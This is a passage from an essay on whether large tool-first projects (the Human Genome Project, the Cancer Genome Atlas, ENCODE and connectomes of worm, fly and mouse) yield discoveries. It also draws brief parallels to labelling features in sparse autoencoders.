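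Medicine gained much less at first. In 2000 the White House hoped for "a new era of molecular medicine". Ten years later Nature asked whether human health had benefited, and summed up the answer of both Collins and Craig Venter, who had led Celera, as "not much".

### Why so many people could reuse the sequence

Four conditions seem to explain why a sequence that nobody had collected for any one question became useful for so many.

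The Human Genome Project had a defined end point. Everyone could agree on what a complete sequence was and how much of it was done, because progress was a count of letters read. Nature noted that therapies were unlikely to have such clear measures. Sparse autoencoders also lack them, since interpretability researchers can always train a larger one and nobody knows how many features a complete set would contain.

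The project's sequence had an error rate that others could check. The National Research Council suggested that an independent unit re-sequence a small fraction of each group's output. If two laboratories read the same stretch of DNA and disagree about one letter in ten thousand, they learn something about their accuracy without needing a theory of what the stretch does.

Biologists could already read part of the genome, because in the 1960s they had worked out how three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein. With this code they could predict a candidate gene's protein and look for a similar one in yeast. They had no such code for the about 95% of the genome that doesn't code for proteins, so Rechsteiner's objection was strongest there. Interpreting that part became the job of the ENCODE project.

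Finally, researchers already had questions that the sequence could help answer. *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter on the project's origins, describes a *Science* commentary in which Renato Dulbecco, a cancer biologist, had argued that the sequence would be fundamental to understanding cancer, chronic disease, evolution and development. In *Origins of the Human Genome Project*, Cook-Deegan explains that the sequence attracted disease researchers because finding a gene gives them a "molecular handle" on a problem they had been unable to approach. Laboratories looking for disease genes could use each new stretch of sequence as soon as it appeared.

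The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg argued around 1990 that the Human Genome Project would reveal very little for its cost. By 2010 he was calling its successes "indisputable" and writing that tens of thousands of research programmes had benefited enormously from the database.

These conditions come from one success, so they need checking against other cases. Cancer sequencing is a good test because American funders modelled it on the Human Genome Project and gave it to some of the same managers, but a tumour is a very different sequencing target.

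### Discovery science and the quarrel over cancer

By 2000, supporters of large-scale biology were calling their work "discovery science," a term that Thomas, in *Beyond Serendipity*, credits to Leroy Hood, who had spent his career on both biology and the machines for doing it. Hood and his colleagues used it for work that lists the parts of a system, such as all its genes or proteins, regardless of any hypothesis about how the system functions. They wanted it to support hypothesis-driven research, not replace it. Discovery science would supply the lists, researchers would change something in the cell and measure all the parts again, and hypothesis-driven laboratories would test the resulting ideas. Their example was yeast, where having the whole genome sequence had changed how geneticists worked. They also pointed out that the equipment was too big for the usual small university group, which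 is why the idea had consequences for funding.

In April 2010 *Nature* printed two opposing articles on whether discovery science was working in cancer research. Weinberg argued against it in "Hypotheses first", but he supported some large-scale methods. He praised studies that measure which genes are active in a tumour, because they had shown that some cancers thought to be a single disease were several types that respond differently to treatment. He also liked experiments that switch off genes one after another across the genome, since the researcher knows beforehand what kind of effect to look for.

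He was much less impressed by tumour sequencing. It had identified several new cancer genes, such as BRAF and IDH1, but it had not settled how many mutations it takes to make a tumour, and it had led to few major breakthroughs in understanding how individual tumours develop. Each insight had cost a great deal, although he expected this to change as sequencing got cheaper. He asked whether one large project was worth "20 or 30 small-scale, hypothesis-driven projects", and feared that talented young people would leave a field in which small laboratories couldn't get funding.

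In his reply, "Data first", Todd Golub argued that the genome projects had produced breakthroughs that hypothesis-driven research could not. Cottenie, in *hypotheses or data first*, quotes Golub's central claim that without comprehensive data "it will be difficult to distinguish signal from noise", and objects that a researcher needs some hypothesis to decide what counts as signal.

Weinberg listed IDH1 among the modest returns, but it is a good example for Golub's side because few cancer researchers would have had a reason to start with it. The gene makes an ordinary metabolic enzyme, which carries out much the same reaction as one step of the Krebs cycle, the pathway by which cells get energy from food, but in a different part of the cell. *The value of cancer genomics* (2010), a blog post from the same month, describes how sequencing found IDH1 mutations in a brain cancer and a leukaemia,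 and how the altered enzyme seemed to change the balance of chemicals in the cell.

### What cancer sequencing returned

The Cancer Genome Atlas was the largest test of the two positions. It began in 2006 with a $100 million pilot on three cancers, and by 2016 it had covered 33 cancers and more than 11,000 samples. Plutynski interviewed several of the scientists who ran it.

Much of the work went into separating "driver" mutations, which help a tumour to grow, from "passengers", which happen to be there. The scientists expected more samples to make the drivers stand out, but at first the list of apparent drivers grew into the hundreds. In 178 lung tumours the standard analysis picked out 450 genes, including some for smell receptors. The gene for titin, a muscle protein, kept appearing. Titin is the largest human protein, so its gene has the longest coding sequence and collects more chance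 mutations there than other genes.

A simplified example shows why extra data made this worse. Suppose the analysis assumes that every gene picks up one chance mutation per ten tumours, but one gene picks up two because it is long. In ten tumours the researchers expect one mutation and see two, a difference that could easily be chance. In a thousand they expect 100 and see about 200. Chance alone would usually move the count by only 10 or so, so the harmless gene appears, with overwhelming statistical significance, to drive cancer.

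In 2013, Michael Lawrence and his colleagues traced much of the problem to this kind of assumption, and corrected for the way mutation rates differ between genes, patients and cancers. By one estimate, as many as 40% of the drivers in the atlas's original papers may have been false. Golub was right that the scientists needed a lot of data to tell signal from noise, since they couldn't have measured the differences in mutation rates without sequencing many tumours. But Cottenie's objection also holds, because they misread the data until somebody had a better hypothesis about where mutations come from.

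Tumours also lack the first of the four conditions, because a tumour is a population of cells that keeps changing, so there is no single sequence to complete. The atlas took its samples at first diagnosis, and later work showed that doctors may need several samples as the disease progresses. The atlas initially read each stretch about 30 times, and some researchers now want 150. The scientists could check whether they had read a letter correctly but had no comparable check on whether a mutation was a driver.

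The atlas still produced findings that Weinberg could not have known about in 2010. It sorted breast cancers into four main molecular types, and showed that some cancers from different tissues resemble each other more than cancers from the same tissue do. Tim Ley's group, working on a leukaemia, expected to find a handful of mutations shared by all the cells of one patient's tumour, and found more than 500. This catalogue led the group to a hypothesis it could test, that most of the mutations had built up harmlessly in blood stem cells over the patient's life, before the cancer began. In 2012 the group published evidence that the number of these mutations increases with the patient's age.

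The medical record is mixed. Collins promoted the atlas with the example of gefitinib, a drug aimed at one altered protein, but regulators had approved it in 2003, before the atlas existed. Two of the genes on Weinberg's list of modest dividends led to drugs. American regulators approved vemurafenib, which blocks mutant BRAF, for melanoma in 2011, and vorasidenib, which blocks mutant IDH1 and IDH2, for some brain tumours in 2024. Vorasidenib was approved about 16 years after sequencing found the brain-tumour mutation, so anyone judging the programme after its first few years would have missed it. Developing the drug also took a long series of question-first studies of what the altered enzyme does.

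Genome-wide association studies have followed a similar course. They compare common DNA variants in thousands of people with and without a disease, rather than starting from a suspected gene. Nature said in 2010 that these studies had had "only limited success". In a review that year, quoted in a reader's comment on *The value of cancer genomics*, Jon McClellan and Mary-Claire King went further and suggested that many of the reported associations had nothing to do with disease risk. That now looks too pessimistic, since other groups have replicated many of the associations. Their claim that such studies can almost never establish what causes a disease was stronger, because a typical result identifies a stretch of DNA but not the gene it affects.

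The clearest success combined tool-first and question-first research. Doctors had known for decades that sickle cell patients tend to be less ill if they have more fetal haemoglobin, the form that babies make before birth, so researchers already had a reason to ask what controls it. Association studies in 2007 and 2008 linked a gene called BCL11A to the amount of fetal haemoglobin in adults' blood, and laboratory work then showed that the gene switches fetal haemoglobin off. In 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits patients' blood stem cells to reduce BCL11A's activity, so that the patients make fetal haemoglobin again.

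## ENCODE and the meaning of a functional annotation

ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, set out to annotate the large part of the genome that biologists couldn't read with the genetic code. It began in 2003 with a trial on 1% of the genome, and by 2012, according to National Geographic's *ENCODE*, 442 scientists had run 24 types of experiment on 147 types of cell. The data have held up well, but the headline claim that came with them, that 80% of the genome is functional, has not.

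### What the assays measured

An assay is a laboratory test for a particular substance or event. Most of ENCODE's assays looked for one of four things:

- Transcription is the copying of DNA into RNA. Researchers extracted RNA from cells, sequenced it and matched it to the genome to see which stretches the cells had copied.
- Protein binding matters because proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and turn nearby genes up or down. Researchers fixed the proteins in place, used an antibody to pull out one kind of protein with the DNA stuck to it, and sequenced that DNA.
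- Open chromatin is DNA that lies exposed. Most DNA winds tightly around proteins called histones, and an enzyme that cuts DNA reaches the exposed stretches more easily.
- Histone marks are chemical tags on the histones. Some usually accompany active genes and others accompany silent ones.

The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, reported that 80.4% of the genome took part in at least one such event in at least one type of cell. The same paper has much smaller figures for stricter ways of counting:

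| What counts | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any of the events | 80.4% |
| Transcription | 62% |
| Histone marks | 56.1% |
| Everything except transcription and the broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Sites of open chromatin or protein binding | 19.4% |
| Protein binding | 8.1% |
| Only the short sequences that binding proteins recognise, or the footprints they leave | 8.5% |

The first two classes overlap heavily and account for most of the headline figure. Transcription covers so much partly because genes contain long stretches called introns, which the cell copies into RNA and then cuts out. Protein-coding genes span about a third of the genome from start to stop, but only 1.2% of the genome specifies protein. Geneticist Mike White's blog post *ENCODE Decodes the genome… but how much is functional?* (The Finch and Pea, 2012) called counting introns as functional "a pretty low bar".

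The total is also higher because a stretch counts if it is active in any cell type. In the six or so cell types the consortium studied most closely, open chromatin covered an average of 1.0% of the genome in each cell type and 3.9% across all of them combined. Every new cell type added thousands of sites, and the consortium estimated that it had found only about half of all sites. ENCODE therefore had no end point like the one that made the Human Genome Project easy to judge.

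### From "active" to "functional"

The consortium defined a functional element as a stretch of DNA that encodes a product or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". The 80% figure was correct by that definition. But reproducibility only guards against measurement errors. A protein can stick to the same stretch of DNA in every experiment even if that stretch is useless.

Most readers, including most biologists, take "function" to mean that the DNA does something the organism needs. The Finch and Pea's *An ode to junk* recounts how Ewan Birney, who coordinated ENCODE's analysis, explained that the project used the word to mean only "not biochemically inert" in at least one assay. Very few people would have reported that as a discovery about junk DNA. Eddy (2013), in *The ENCODE project*, blamed the project's publicity for a misleading story that all the textbooks were wrong.

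An assay's value as evidence of function depends on how often it gives a positive result on DNA that does nothing useful, and ENCODE had not measured that. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the genome matters to the organism, and that 95% of this DNA is active in some assay. For 80% of the whole genome to be active, about 78% of the DNA that doesn't matter must be active too. The chance that an active stretch matters is then 0.095 ÷ 0.80, or about 12%, barely better than the 10% for a stretch picked at random. If only 5% of the DNA that doesn't matter were active, the chance would be about 68%.

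### What the critics meant by function

Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, wrote the angriest criticism. They objected that the claim conflicted with estimates that evolution has conserved less than 10% of the genome. Behind this lay a distinction that philosophers of biology had drawn earlier, between two meanings of function:

- A part's causal role is whatever it does. A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping sound and adds weight to the body.
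- A part's selected effect is the thing it does that explains why natural selection kept it. For a heart, that is pumping blood.

ENCODE's assays detect activity, which is at most evidence of a causal role, but the headline suggested selected effects. Graur's group later mocked this mistake in *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (2015) with the example of a car hitting a pedestrian. By the same reasoning, the hood's function would be to harm pedestrians and the pedestrian's function would be to dent hoods.

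The evolutionary biologist W. Ford Doolittle made a calmer argument in *Is junk DNA bunk?* (2013), starting from the fact that genome size has little to do with how complex an organism seems. Lungfish have about 30 times as much DNA as humans (Science News, *Reports of junk DNA's 'demise' were based on junky logic*), and some single-celled amoebae have up to 100 times as much (Eddy 2012, *The C-value paradox, junk DNA and ENCODE*). Doolittle asked what would happen if somebody ran ENCODE's assays on much larger genomes. If they found about as many elements as in humans, most of the extra DNA would be junk, or would matter only for its bulk. If the number of elements rose with genome size, then either lungfish are far more complex than people, they spread the same functions over more DNA, or ENCODE's definition includes many sites that biologists wouldn't normally call functional. The last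 seems the most likely.

Sean Eddy, who had helped plan ENCODE, told Scientific American in *Friction over Function* that the genome looked more like "a glorious mess" than a perfect machine. Part of the reasoning is that every generation adds new mutations, and humans would have died out if mutations in most parts of the genome did serious harm.

### How much DNA evolution has preserved

Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so functional DNA changes more slowly than the rest. Biologists can therefore estimate the functional share of the genome by measuring how much of it is under this constraint. In 2014 Chris Rands and his colleagues at Oxford estimated that about 8% of the human genome is currently constrained. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) gives a range of 3–15% across studies, with higher figures from methods that allow for fast-changing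 but still constrained DNA. In 2023 the Zoonomia project compared 240 mammals and estimated roughly 11%. Newer methods have raised the estimate a little, but it remains far below ENCODE's 80%.

Constraint is also an imperfect test of function. The Finch and Pea's *So I take it you aren't happy with ENCODE…* (2013) pointed out that Graur's group had equated function with conservation, just as ENCODE had equated it with activity. A functional stretch of DNA can be too new, or too particular to one species, for a comparison between species to detect.

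Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, went further and called the argument from conservation circular. To judge whether a stretch of DNA is changing slowly, researchers compare it with DNA they assume changes freely, often the remains of old transposons, sequences that once copied themselves around the genome. If some of those remains are functional, the estimate of constraint comes out too low. This is a fair objection to the exact figure, but a very large part of the DNA used for comparison would have to be functional to raise the estimate from about 10% to 80%. Mattick and Dinger would also still need to explain why the lungfish genome is so much larger than ours. They suggest that many such cases are due to extra copies of the whole genome, along with varying amounts of repetitive DNA.

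The ENCODE consortium had some evidence of its own for recent selection. It found that 65% of the non-repetitive DNA unique to primates lay in ENCODE elements. Genetic variants inside those elements tended to be rarer among people than variants outside, as one would expect if some of the variants were harmful. But that is an average over more than 200,000 variants, and a minority of important sites could produce it. The consortium claimed only that selection was acting on "at least some" of these regions.

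### Running the assays on random DNA

Eddy proposed measuring the missing background rate directly, by synthesising a chromosome of about a hundred million random letters, putting it into cells and running ENCODE's assays on it. Random DNA has no evolutionary history, so its activity would show how much to expect from DNA without a selected function. *Genomic indicators of gene function* similarly describes "junk" as a null hypothesis that researchers have to reject before they claim a function.

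White had already tried something similar on a small scale with a reporter assay, in which researchers place a short piece of DNA next to a gene whose output is easy to measure and check whether the output changes. His 2012 post describes testing more than 1,000 random sequences, along with several thousand from the genome. Many of the random sequences were active. In work published in 2013, he and his colleagues ran the assay in cultured retinas from newborn mice. They compared about 1,300 sequences that a retinal protein called Crx binds in the genome with about 3,000 controls. The bound sequences produced strong activity, but unbound sequences from the genome with as many copies of Crx's recognition motif were no more active than background. The assay could identify DNA that probably regulates genes only because the researchers knew the background level of activity.

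Larger experiments have given different answers in different cells. Gvozdenov, Barcutean and Struhl (2023) studied 18,000 letters of random DNA in yeast and found that the cells copied it into RNA at levels similar to those of ordinary genes.

In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) reversed a 101,000-letter stretch of human DNA around the gene HPRT1, which kept its overall composition but destroyed its instructions. Yeast cells transcribed the reversed DNA widely, but mouse embryonic stem cells did not transcribe it and put silencing marks on it instead. They probably did this because the reversal had almost quadrupled the number of places where a C comes just before a G. When the researchers built a version without any of those pairs, most of the silencing marks went away, but the mouse cells still did not transcribe it.

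This result supports ENCODE a little, because it suggests that mammalian cells don't simply transcribe whatever DNA they contain. But it also raises a problem for the 80% figure, because ENCODE mapped silencing marks as well as activating ones, so a meaningless stretch that a cell had shut down could still have counted as functional.

The closest test in human cells suggests the opposite. Brett Adey and Austen Ganley, at the University of Auckland, used a human cell line into which a Japanese group had put 35 million letters of DNA from thale cress, a small plant. They checked that the plant DNA was effectively random to the human cell, then counted the places where the cell began transcribing it. According to Sandwalk's *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025), which quotes New Scientist's report of the then unpublished work, non-coding plant DNA had about 80% as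 many transcription start sites per thousand letters as non-coding human DNA.

Sandwalk, a blog by the biochemist Larry Moran, takes this to mean that nearly all the activity ENCODE saw was noise. That goes a bit too far, because even if the plant DNA is the right baseline, about 20% of human start sites still need another explanation, possibly function. Adey, Maddock and colleagues, including Dinger, have since published *Pervasive transcription in the human genome exceeds background noise* (2026). Their result and the plant DNA result can both be true. Nobody has yet run the full set of ENCODE's assays on a hundred million random letters in human cells, and the difference between the mouse and human experiments makes the exact outcome hard to predict.

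### The consortium's reply, and the use of the data

Manolis Kellis and other members of the consortium replied in 2014 that biologists have three kinds of evidence about function and that each answers a different question:

- Genetic evidence comes from changing a stretch of DNA and seeing what happens. It can miss DNA that matters only in conditions nobody tested, or DNA that has a backup.
- Evolutionary evidence shows what selection has preserved, and can miss recent functions.
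- Biochemical evidence shows where and in which cells something is happening. It covers the most DNA but can't by itself separate function from noise.

They recommended combining all three and found that stronger biochemical signals tended to go with more conservation. Sandwalk (2014) complained that the consortium was pretending it had never meant the original claim. The complaint has some merit, but the 2014 position is a good one whatever the motive for adopting it. The project's wording had also changed by 2020, when its *Perspectives on ENCODE* listed nearly a million "candidate" regulatory elements in the human genome that "may serve functional roles". Calling an element a candidate makes the annotation a hypothesis to test.

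Researchers who reject the headline still have good reasons to use the data. Most of the DNA variants that association studies link to disease lie outside the protein-coding genes, and ENCODE can show which of them fall in regions that are active in a relevant kind of cell. *Characterization and identification of hidden rare variants in the human genome* (2015) checked its variants against ENCODE's maps of open chromatin, binding sites and enhancers, the stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity. Google DeepMind later trained AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, partly on ENCODE's measurements, a use nobody was planning for when ENCODE began in 2003.

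The sickle cell treatment that reduces BCL11A's activity shows how an activity map can lead researchers to a real function. The treatment cuts an enhancer that raises the gene's activity in the cells that become red blood cells. Researchers located the enhancer using genetic variants in the region along with open chromatin and histone marks, the same kinds of evidence that ENCODE collected. The map gave them a short list of candidate sites, and they identified the one that mattered by disrupting it and finding that BCL11A's activity fell.

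Eddy called ENCODE a success that its missteps had overshadowed. Graur told Popular Science in *The Drama Over Project Encode* that big science should publish data and leave the analysis to small science. That division of labour suits a tool-first programme, but it doesn't answer an objection from the evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen, who thought that projects like ENCODE take money from the individual scientists who have made most discoveries (WBUR, 2012). Heavy use of ENCODE's data can't show what those scientists would have found with the money.

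### Labels on features

Interpretability researchers face the same ambiguity when they label the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Suppose a feature is most active on contracts and court rulings, and a researcher labels it "legal language". The label describes what activates the feature, as ENCODE's annotations described where proteins bind, but not what the network uses the feature for. The network might use it to choose formal vocabulary or to predict a citation, or later layers may hardly respond to it. A label for the feature's use would describe how the output changes when the feature changes, which a researcher can't learn from the texts on which it is most active.

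The parallel is loose because intervening on a feature is easier than intervening on DNA. Researchers can set a feature to zero and rerun the model on the same thousands of texts in an afternoon, whereas a biologist has to edit the DNA and grow the cells, and may still pick the wrong tissue. Researchers who have the training data can even estimate something like a selected effect by measuring how much worse the model predicts that data without the feature. Interpretability researchers therefore have less reason to stop at an activity label. However, while a stretch of DNA exists whether or not anyone runs an assay on it, a feature may partly be a product of the SAE. This is why some researchers have also trained SAEs on networks with random weights.

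## Connectomics: what complete wiring diagrams made possible

A connectome is neuroscience's nearest equivalent to a genome sequence. It is complete when it includes every neuron and connection, and researchers can compare it with another animal's. But neuroscientists have no equivalent of the genetic code, and nobody can predict what an animal will do from the connections alone.

In 2012 the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and Anthony Movshon debated at Columbia University how much complete wiring diagrams matter. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Seung expected a complete map to reveal how the brain computes, while Movshon thought someone could know every connection and still not understand how electrical signals become behaviour. Since then researchers have completed wiring diagrams of whole brains and tested predictions made from them, and the results partly support both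 views.

### How researchers make a connectome, and what it leaves out

Researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. These corrections took 33 person-years for the first complete fly brain, according to Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Another program finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. The program's developers claim about 95% accuracy after dropping any connection with fewer than five synapses, according to *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*.

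The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, took much longer per neuron. The biologist Gerry Rubin, who joined the British laboratory behind it as a student in 1971, told International Business Times in *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that his colleagues had bought a giant computer to trace the neurons. After about two years they gave up on it and traced them by hand, on photographic prints with coloured markers. Sydney Brenner and three colleagues published the map of all 302 neurons in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) points out that the map still had a major gap in the worm's nerve cord, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming that some neurons were typical of others.

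The finished map is a large table in which the entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. It omits several things that affect what the neurons do:

- Strength: the table counts synapses, but one synapse may pass on much more current than another.
- Sign: a neuron may excite its neighbours or inhibit them. Researchers usually infer which from the chemical it seems to release.
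- Electrical synapses: some cells pass current to each other directly. The fly maps don't include these links, though the worm map does.
- Signals outside synapses: neurons also release chemicals, such as neuropeptides, that drift to cells they don't touch.
- Change: the map shows one animal at one moment, so it can't show how experience alters the connections.

Unlike interpretability researchers, connectome researchers have to estimate the strengths and signs of connections, and their estimates may not hold for another animal. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares two flies and finds that strong connections were largely the same in both, but the number of synapses in a connection varied a surprising amount, even between the two sides of one brain.

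### The worm: a map without a prediction

Martin Chalfie and his colleagues used the worm's wiring diagram before it was published in full. A worm backs away from a light touch on the head and speeds up after one on the tail. To find the neurons responsible, Chalfie's group chose candidates from the diagram, killed them with a laser and watched which worms stopped responding. Others used the same method to study feeding, egg-laying and the response to smells, and by 2013 biologists had assigned a role in behaviour to more than 60% of the worm's neuron types.

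They had much less success predicting which connections mattered, and most early guesses about how signals flowed through the diagram were wrong. The touch neurons in the tail make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron, but only one of those classes is essential for the response, and it accounts for two of the chemical synapses and two electrical ones. In the head, two synapses out of 58 carry the essential signal.

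The same wiring can support several behaviours. The sensory neuron ADL makes the worm avoid a certain pheromone through its chemical synapses, but encourages it to gather with other worms through its electrical synapses. In the crab's stomach, chemicals acting on a small circuit can silence existing connections or move a neuron from one rhythm to another. Eve Marder, who studies that circuit, and Cori Bargmann, who studies the worm, asked in a 2013 commentary what information modellers would need besides the connections. The Transmitter notes that the fly maps still lacked some of this basic information more than a decade later.

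Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the wiring diagram against measurements of how signals travel between neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and glow when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the other neurons in the head. The 113 worms provided data on 23,433 pairs of head neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs.

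About 6% of the pairs responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Directly wired neurons were more likely to respond to each other than distant ones, so the map was informative. However, many directly wired pairs reliably showed no response. Since a signal can also take indirect routes, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole wiring diagram and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones. The agreement (*R*², where 1 is perfect) was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have done better.

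The simulation may have had the wrong connection strengths and signs, so the researchers fitted both to their own measurements, using only connections on the map. The agreement improved but stayed poor. Agreement was also somewhat better in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides in the usual way, which suggests that part of the mismatch came from chemical signals outside synapses. For example, activating a neuron called RID set off strong responses in three types of neuron that it doesn't connect to directly, and those responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants.

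These findings may not generalise far. The engineered worms crawled at a fifth of normal speed or less, so their nervous systems may not have worked normally, and the simulation relied on assumptions about timing that could be wrong. Randi and colleagues also note that signalling by drifting chemicals may suit a small animal like a worm better than one with a large brain. But the RID result doesn't depend on the simulation, and the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous brain activity better than any model built from the wiring.

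### The fly: predictions that worked

In 2024 a large consortium, partly funded by the BRAIN Initiative, published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, its main paper, acknowledges that efforts to make such maps had been controversial. The predictions that followed were much better than the worm's history would suggest, though to make the best of them researchers added something that wasn't in the wiring.

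Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, added knowledge of where signals enter and leave. Their model treats every neuron as identical. Its voltage leaks back towards −52 millivolts, and if incoming signals push it up to −45 it fires and resets. When neuron *j* fires, the input to neuron *i* jumps by

*w* = (+1 or −1) × (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts,

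where the sign depends on the chemical that *j* probably releases. The 0.275 is the only number the researchers adjusted themselves. The rest came from the map, from neurotransmitter predictions or from earlier work on flies.

They then switched on the neurons that taste sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the tube the fly eats with. MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection weights at random, it fired in only one of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring. All ten cell types that earlier experiments had linked to feeding responded to sugar in the model.

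The model also made predictions that nobody had tested. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons, named Ir94e after a receptor, attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons inhibit MN9, though not enough to stop the response to strong sugar, and experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons would fail to activate a cell to which it has 78 direct synapses, although synapse counts alone would probably have suggested the opposite.

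Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of their model's predictions, and 91% agreed with experiment. That figure includes a screen in which they activated 106 cell types in flies to see which ones made the proboscis extend. Only 14 did, so predicting "no" every time would have been right 87% of the time. The model was right 95% of the time, and 10 of the 11 cell types it picked out did make the proboscis extend. Without the screen, its accuracy on the remaining tests was 84%.

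The model failed on some circuits that work by inhibition, because its neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting one has no effect unless another signal is already driving it. It also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides. The worm experiments would lead one to expect this second failure.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built 50 models with the wiring of the fly's motion-vision pathway and added a task, training them to detect movement in short films. The training set the unknown strengths to values that let the circuit perform the task. The models' activity closely matched recordings from 26 earlier studies of living flies, and the models identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, which biologists already knew. Srinivas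 Turaga, who led the work with Jakob Macke, understates the task's contribution when he says in *Building a connectome constrained model of the fruit fly visual system* that the work used "only measurements of the connectivity".

Both projects chose well-studied circuits because those had experiments to check against. John Tuthill, who models how flies walk, told The Transmitter that most published models had predicted simple functions that recordings had already explained, so the success rate on less familiar circuits could well be lower. In a 2025 preprint on the visual system, Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin found that physically large neurons in living flies didn't necessarily respond to a large part of the visual field, as models of this kind often assume they do. Cell types that shared inputs didn't necessarily respond alike, either. Clandinin thinks connectome models give a "sketch"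 of what a region does and shouldn't be trusted cell by cell.

Some researchers have tried to infer function from wiring alone. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, argues from the connections that six cell types help the fly see shapes, and offers this as a prediction for others to test. Analyses of the whole brain are harder to reconcile, even though they started from maps of the same animal's wiring. Some find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread widely, whereas *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes small groups of neurons that hardly affect the rest. That paper concludes that only experiments that disturb the neurons can settle the question.

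The map's most dependable use may be the modest one of speeding up the search for the neurons behind a behaviour. Seung told The Transmitter that it has cut years from this search, because researchers no longer chase connections that don't exist. He has a stake in saying so, but there are examples to support him. Steven Calle-Schuler's group already knew that flies aim their grooming at whichever part of the head something touches, and wanted to know how. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) used the fly map to trace the circuits involved. This is question-first research with a tool that others had already funded.

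### The mouse: recordings and wiring from one animal

No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain because it is far too big, so the MICrONS project mapped one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The researchers first recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons while a mouse watched films, then sliced and reconstructed the same tissue. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that the reconstruction contains about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) published the dataset in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

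*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used activity recordings and wiring data from the same cells to show that neurons that respond to similar images tend to connect to each other, even after allowing for the fact that nearby neurons have more opportunities to connect. Neither kind of data alone could have established this. The finding is about averages, though, and doesn't show what any one circuit computes.

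### Simulated flies

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a simulation of a complete fly brain to a virtual body that could walk, feed and groom. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Shiu and colleagues had already published the brain model, and that Eon had not released the new part, which linked the model to the body. Shiu now works at Eon. The company's announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives his model's accuracy as 95%. That matches the result for the screen of 106 cell types, but the paper's overall figure is 91%.

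The claim is weakest at the link between the brain model and the body. The 2024 map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that move its legs. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), the system uses a few neurons in place of the nerve cord. Two control turning, another sets the forward speed, and MN9 extends the proboscis. The virtual fly's walking is therefore poor evidence that the map contains the instructions for walking.

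In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading a realistic body can be. They connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly, randomly assigning signals from the fly's legs to the worm's sensory neurons. They trained a separate network by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs. Only the added network had learned, and they think a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's brain. The eLife reviewers found the evidence for the basic point solid but wanted more extensive analyses.

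The same objection applies to many of the fly demonstrations that spread online in September 2026, after the release of a male fly's connectome that includes the nerve cord. Mineault examined those whose code he could find, and most didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. One of them, a fly that plays the video game Beat Saber, had learned one track and couldn't play others.

A more careful attempt came in November, when Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a model at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting. According to Xu (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, his team matched each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and matched thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that of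 living flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons during forward walking also made the virtual fly turn. The match in neural activity is better evidence than a realistic gait, because it compares the inside of the model with the inside of the animal. Other groups haven't yet been able to check the model. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist who helped build the connectome behind it, called the approach very promising and said she looked forward to trying the model once it is released.

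## The BRAIN Initiative and the assessments of its first decade

The BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in April 2013, helped fund the fly connectome. In 2014 a working group led by Cori Bargmann and the Stanford neuroscientist William Newsome gave NIH a plan for the initiative, called *BRAIN 2025*.

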